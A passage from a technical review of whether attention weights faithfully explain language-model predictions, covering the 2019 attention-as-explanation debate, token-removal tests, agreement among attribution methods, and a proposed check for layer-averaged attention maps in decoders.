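Here $C$ is the number of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients was 0.37, and between attention and the effect of leaving out one word at a time it was about 0.30. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, $\tau$ with gradients rose to about 0.65.

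Part of this rise was guaranteed because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they calculated the gradients. In the simpler encoder, the output's sensitivity to a word is then the word's attention weight times a factor that depends on its vector. The LSTM lacks this direct link because each of its vectors also depends on the surrounding words.

For the second condition, they shuffled the weights, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They found very different weights for many texts. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words indicate a positive case.

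Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from altered weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, so no trained model had to produce them. Such weights are easy to find because many sets of weights give the same output on long texts, especially in a binary classifier, which reduces a whole review to one number.

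Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models with equal attention weights on every word. On two news datasets, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so altering the attention on those datasets proves little. They then trained a complete model to match the original's predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, although for most datasets the weights could not move as far as in the text-by-text search without changing the predictions.

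Finally, they used each set of weights to guide a simple classifier that processes words one at a time. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
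| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a classifier that had no access to context, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights were worse than equal weights on both film review datasets, even though they came from a model with nearly the same predictions. But because two models with different weights can make nearly the same predictions, a prediction does not determine the weights behind it.

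### Removing what the model attends to

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In their recurrent models with attention over sentences, zeroing the highest weight changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of cases. The evidence for a topic or a rating is often spread over several sentences, so removing one may have no effect even if the weights rank the sentences correctly by importance.

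They therefore kept removing items from the top of the ranking until the decision changed. Ranking by attention weights usually required fewer removals than a random order but more than ranking by gradients. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and the decision changed after far fewer removals.

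*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) repeated the test. A standard LSTM again needed many removals on several datasets before its decision changed, but versions trained to keep their vectors distinct needed far fewer.

Attention also does better in question answering, where even the standard LSTM changed its answer quickly because the top-ranked vectors belonged to the answer words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's method of training an alternative model to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and could not produce different attention weights. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) also reports that attention matters more in tasks that involve two texts. Yet on news questions, Jain and Wallace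 measured a correlation of only 0.20 between attention and gradients. Attention can identify the few decisive words and still rank the hundreds of irrelevant ones differently from gradients.

### From one attention layer to many

All three 2019 papers studied models in which one final set of attention weights feeds directly into the classifier. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention and lower layers might behave differently.

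Of these tests, experiments that alter attention weights apply least well to attention averaged over layers. No part of a transformer uses this average, so an experimenter can't replace it and measure the effect on the output. An experimenter could instead alter the weights in every layer, but many different alterations would leave the average unchanged.

Attention weights became less reliable once each vector contained information from other words. This finding carries over best to transformers, which mix information between tokens in every layer. Removing tokens from the input is possible with any architecture.

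### Agreement with people and with other methods

Comparing a map with the words people highlight measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The comparison can also favour attention. Annotators usually mark only words that support a label, so *Double Trouble* (2021) sets negative scores to zero before comparing them with human highlights. This doesn't change attention weights, which are never negative, but it removes the evidence against the label from methods that produce signed scores.

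Attention can agree consistently with other explanation methods only if those methods agree with each other. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares a model's activations with those for a neutral input) and two approximations of SHAP. They used raw attention weights for a bidirectional LSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT.

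The table gives the average $\tau$ over five datasets. The last column leaves out the comparisons of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the SHAP approximations based on them.

| Model | Attention and the other methods | The other methods among themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| DistilBERT | 0.17 | 0.11 |

On the LSTM, attention disagreed with methods that agreed fairly well with each other. On DistilBERT, rollout agreed with these methods slightly better than the methods agreed with each other. Even the two SHAP approximations, which estimate the same quantity, had a correlation of at most 0.18 on any dataset. A low correlation with one of these methods is therefore weak evidence against a transformer's attention map.

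Kendall's $\tau$ also exaggerates the disagreement. If two methods put the same word first out of ten but rank the other nine in opposite orders, nine pairs agree and 36 disagree, so $\tau$ is −0.6. Neely and colleagues show a review sentence in which nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", although their average correlation was 0.01.

They recommend that people check whether explanations match human intuition for the use in question. That is again a test of plausibility.

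### What it means to remove a token

Removal tests come closer to measuring faithfulness because they record how the model responds when part of its input is removed. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, distinguishes removing one feature at a time, as RFT does, from removing progressively more features. The top-$k$ drop removes a group at once, and the linear datamodeling score uses random groups. In all these tests, the altered text may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response may reflect the damage to the text instead of the loss of the removed words.

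*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of deleting "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves the ungrammatical "This movie great". The usual alternatives cause other distortions:

| Method of removal | What it preserves | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | Only real words in the text | Shifts later tokens and can break the grammar |
| Replace it with [UNK] | Positions | Adds whatever the model associates with an unknown word |
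| Replace it with [MASK] | Positions | The model may infer the missing word |
| Set its embedding to zero | Positions | Creates an input the model never saw in training |
| Block attention to it | Positions | Increases the weights on other tokens |
| Fill the gap with BERT's suggestions | Fluent text | May restore the original meaning |

Mylonas and colleagues decided against replacing words with [MASK] because BERT is trained to predict suitable words for it, which would make important words look unimportant. Using BERT to choose a replacement word can have a similar effect, since the prediction may hardly change if "great" becomes "good". *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages the predictions over ten sampled replacements, which takes more than ten times as long as the other methods.

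Blocking attention works well for ordinary words but badly for sinks, because removing a large weight greatly increases the remaining weights. A removal test on a decoder should therefore leave the sink in place for every ranking. The test should also block attention to the removed word in every layer, because information from that word may otherwise spread through other positions.

Lopardo and colleagues' one-layer analysis gives a precise account of how the replacement affects the result. LIME hides words by replacing them with [UNK]. For a long text with no repeated words, they proved that the score of the word at position $i$ is approximately

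$$\beta_i \approx \frac{3}{2H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} w^h \cdot \left(a_i^h v_i^h - \tilde a_i^h \tilde v_i^h\right)$$

where $w^h$ holds the output weights for head $h$, and $\tilde a_i^h$ and $\tilde v_i^h$ are the attention weight and value vector that [UNK] would have at the same position. LIME thus measures how much more the word contributes than [UNK] would. Gradients have no such term because they replace nothing, so the two methods can give different scores without either being wrong.

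Suppose two words contribute 0.06 and −0.01 to a positive verdict. If [UNK] contributes nothing, the first word matters six times as much as the second. If [UNK] contributes 0.05, subtracting that leaves 0.01 and −0.06, so the second word matters six times as much as the first. The formula assumes a single layer without residual connections or feed-forward blocks, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that errors in such approximations could grow over many layers. The choice of replacement also affects deeper models.

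*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over three ways of removing tokens: deleting them, blocking attention to them, and replacing them with [MASK]. Averaging makes the results depend less on the distortion any one of these introduces, but reporting them separately would also show whether the best explanation method changes with the kind of removal.

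### A flaw in tests for decoders

In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test that uses the scores themselves, not just their order. It keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets it to zero. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the resulting change in the model's next-word probabilities and $D_0$ the change when every embedding is zero, the sufficiency score is

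$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ D_0 - D_{\text{kept}})}{D_0}$$

A high value means the kept tokens were enough to reproduce the original output. A companion metric, Soft-NC, removes each token with a probability equal to its score and measures how much the output changes.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can do well on the sufficiency test just by giving every token a high score. The expected number of kept tokens is the sum of the scores, and keeping more tokens usually makes the output easier to reproduce. An unscaled layer average would do poorly because its scores add up to at most 1, so the test would keep no more than one token on average.

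Their remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Squaring the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, for example, lowers their average from 0.6 to 0.42 without changing their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve. These are the sufficiency results for Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews, where only the order within each of the last two columns matters:

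| Method | Expected words kept in the original test | Original score | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

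Last-layer attention rose from seventh place to first, and Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of setting each token's representation to zero, rose from last to second. Random scores fell from second to last. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, a form of gradient-weighted attention.

No method was clearly best at sufficiency across the five datasets. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on the controlled removal score for Llama, 0.919 against 0.768 for last-layer attention, but this lead came from one set of yes-or-no questions with unusually large scores. On the other four datasets, last-layer attention averaged 0.57 and Grad-ELLM 0.55. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines by its results on these same measures, and using all 32 was not always best. Choosing the number this way gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods with fixed settings.

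Last-layer attention did better than expected from the mixing of tokens in BERT, possibly because attention sinks limit mixing in decoders. It had the highest average sufficiency score on Llama 3.1 70B, and it beat random rankings when Huang and Chan removed whole tokens from the classification texts in order of importance. But when they kept the original attention weights fixed during the controlled sufficiency test, several gradient methods did better than last-layer attention, so part of its success may depend on how the model redirects its attention after a removal. The comparison did not include attention averaged over layers.

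### A check for an averaged map

Since published results seldom cover the exact model, task and way of combining layers, anyone who relies on an averaged map should test it on their own texts. The following check needs no training and works with any open decoder:

1. Collect about 100 typical prompts with the model's outputs, and record the log-probability of each output.
2. For each prompt, rank the input tokens by the layer average, by each layer's own attention (averaged over heads), by closeness to the read-out position, and in five random orders. Leave the sink and other special tokens out of all the rankings.
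3. Block attention to the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens in each ranking, in every layer, and record how far the log-probability of the original output falls.
4. Compare the rankings prompt by prompt, because some outputs are much easier to disrupt than others.

For Llama 3 8B, this means 39 rankings and 118 forward passes per prompt, or 11,800 passes for 100 prompts. If the prompts consist of separate passages, removing whole passages disrupts the grammar less than removing scattered tokens.

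The test includes a recency ranking because decoders often attend strongly to nearby tokens, which often matter for the next word. Suppose the average fall in log-probability is 0.3 for random rankings, 1.1 for recency and 1.2 for the layer-averaged map. The map does far better than random rankings, but recency does almost as well as the map while ignoring the content of the text. With 100 prompts, if the difference between the map and recency has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, its standard error is 0.1, so the map's lead of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

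Selecting the single-layer map with the best measured score tends to overstate how good that layer is. If all 32 layers were equally good and each measured average had an independent random error of 0.1, the best-scoring layer would appear about 0.2 better than it really is. Counting only the best generation step for MACS creates a similar bias. The user should pick the best layer on half of the prompts and compare it with the layer average on the other half.

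A word can be removed by blocking attention to it or by replacing it with a neutral word. Running the comparison both ways shows whether the result depends on the removal method. If the layer average beats a single layer with one method but loses with the other, the comparison gives no reason to prefer the average or the single layer.
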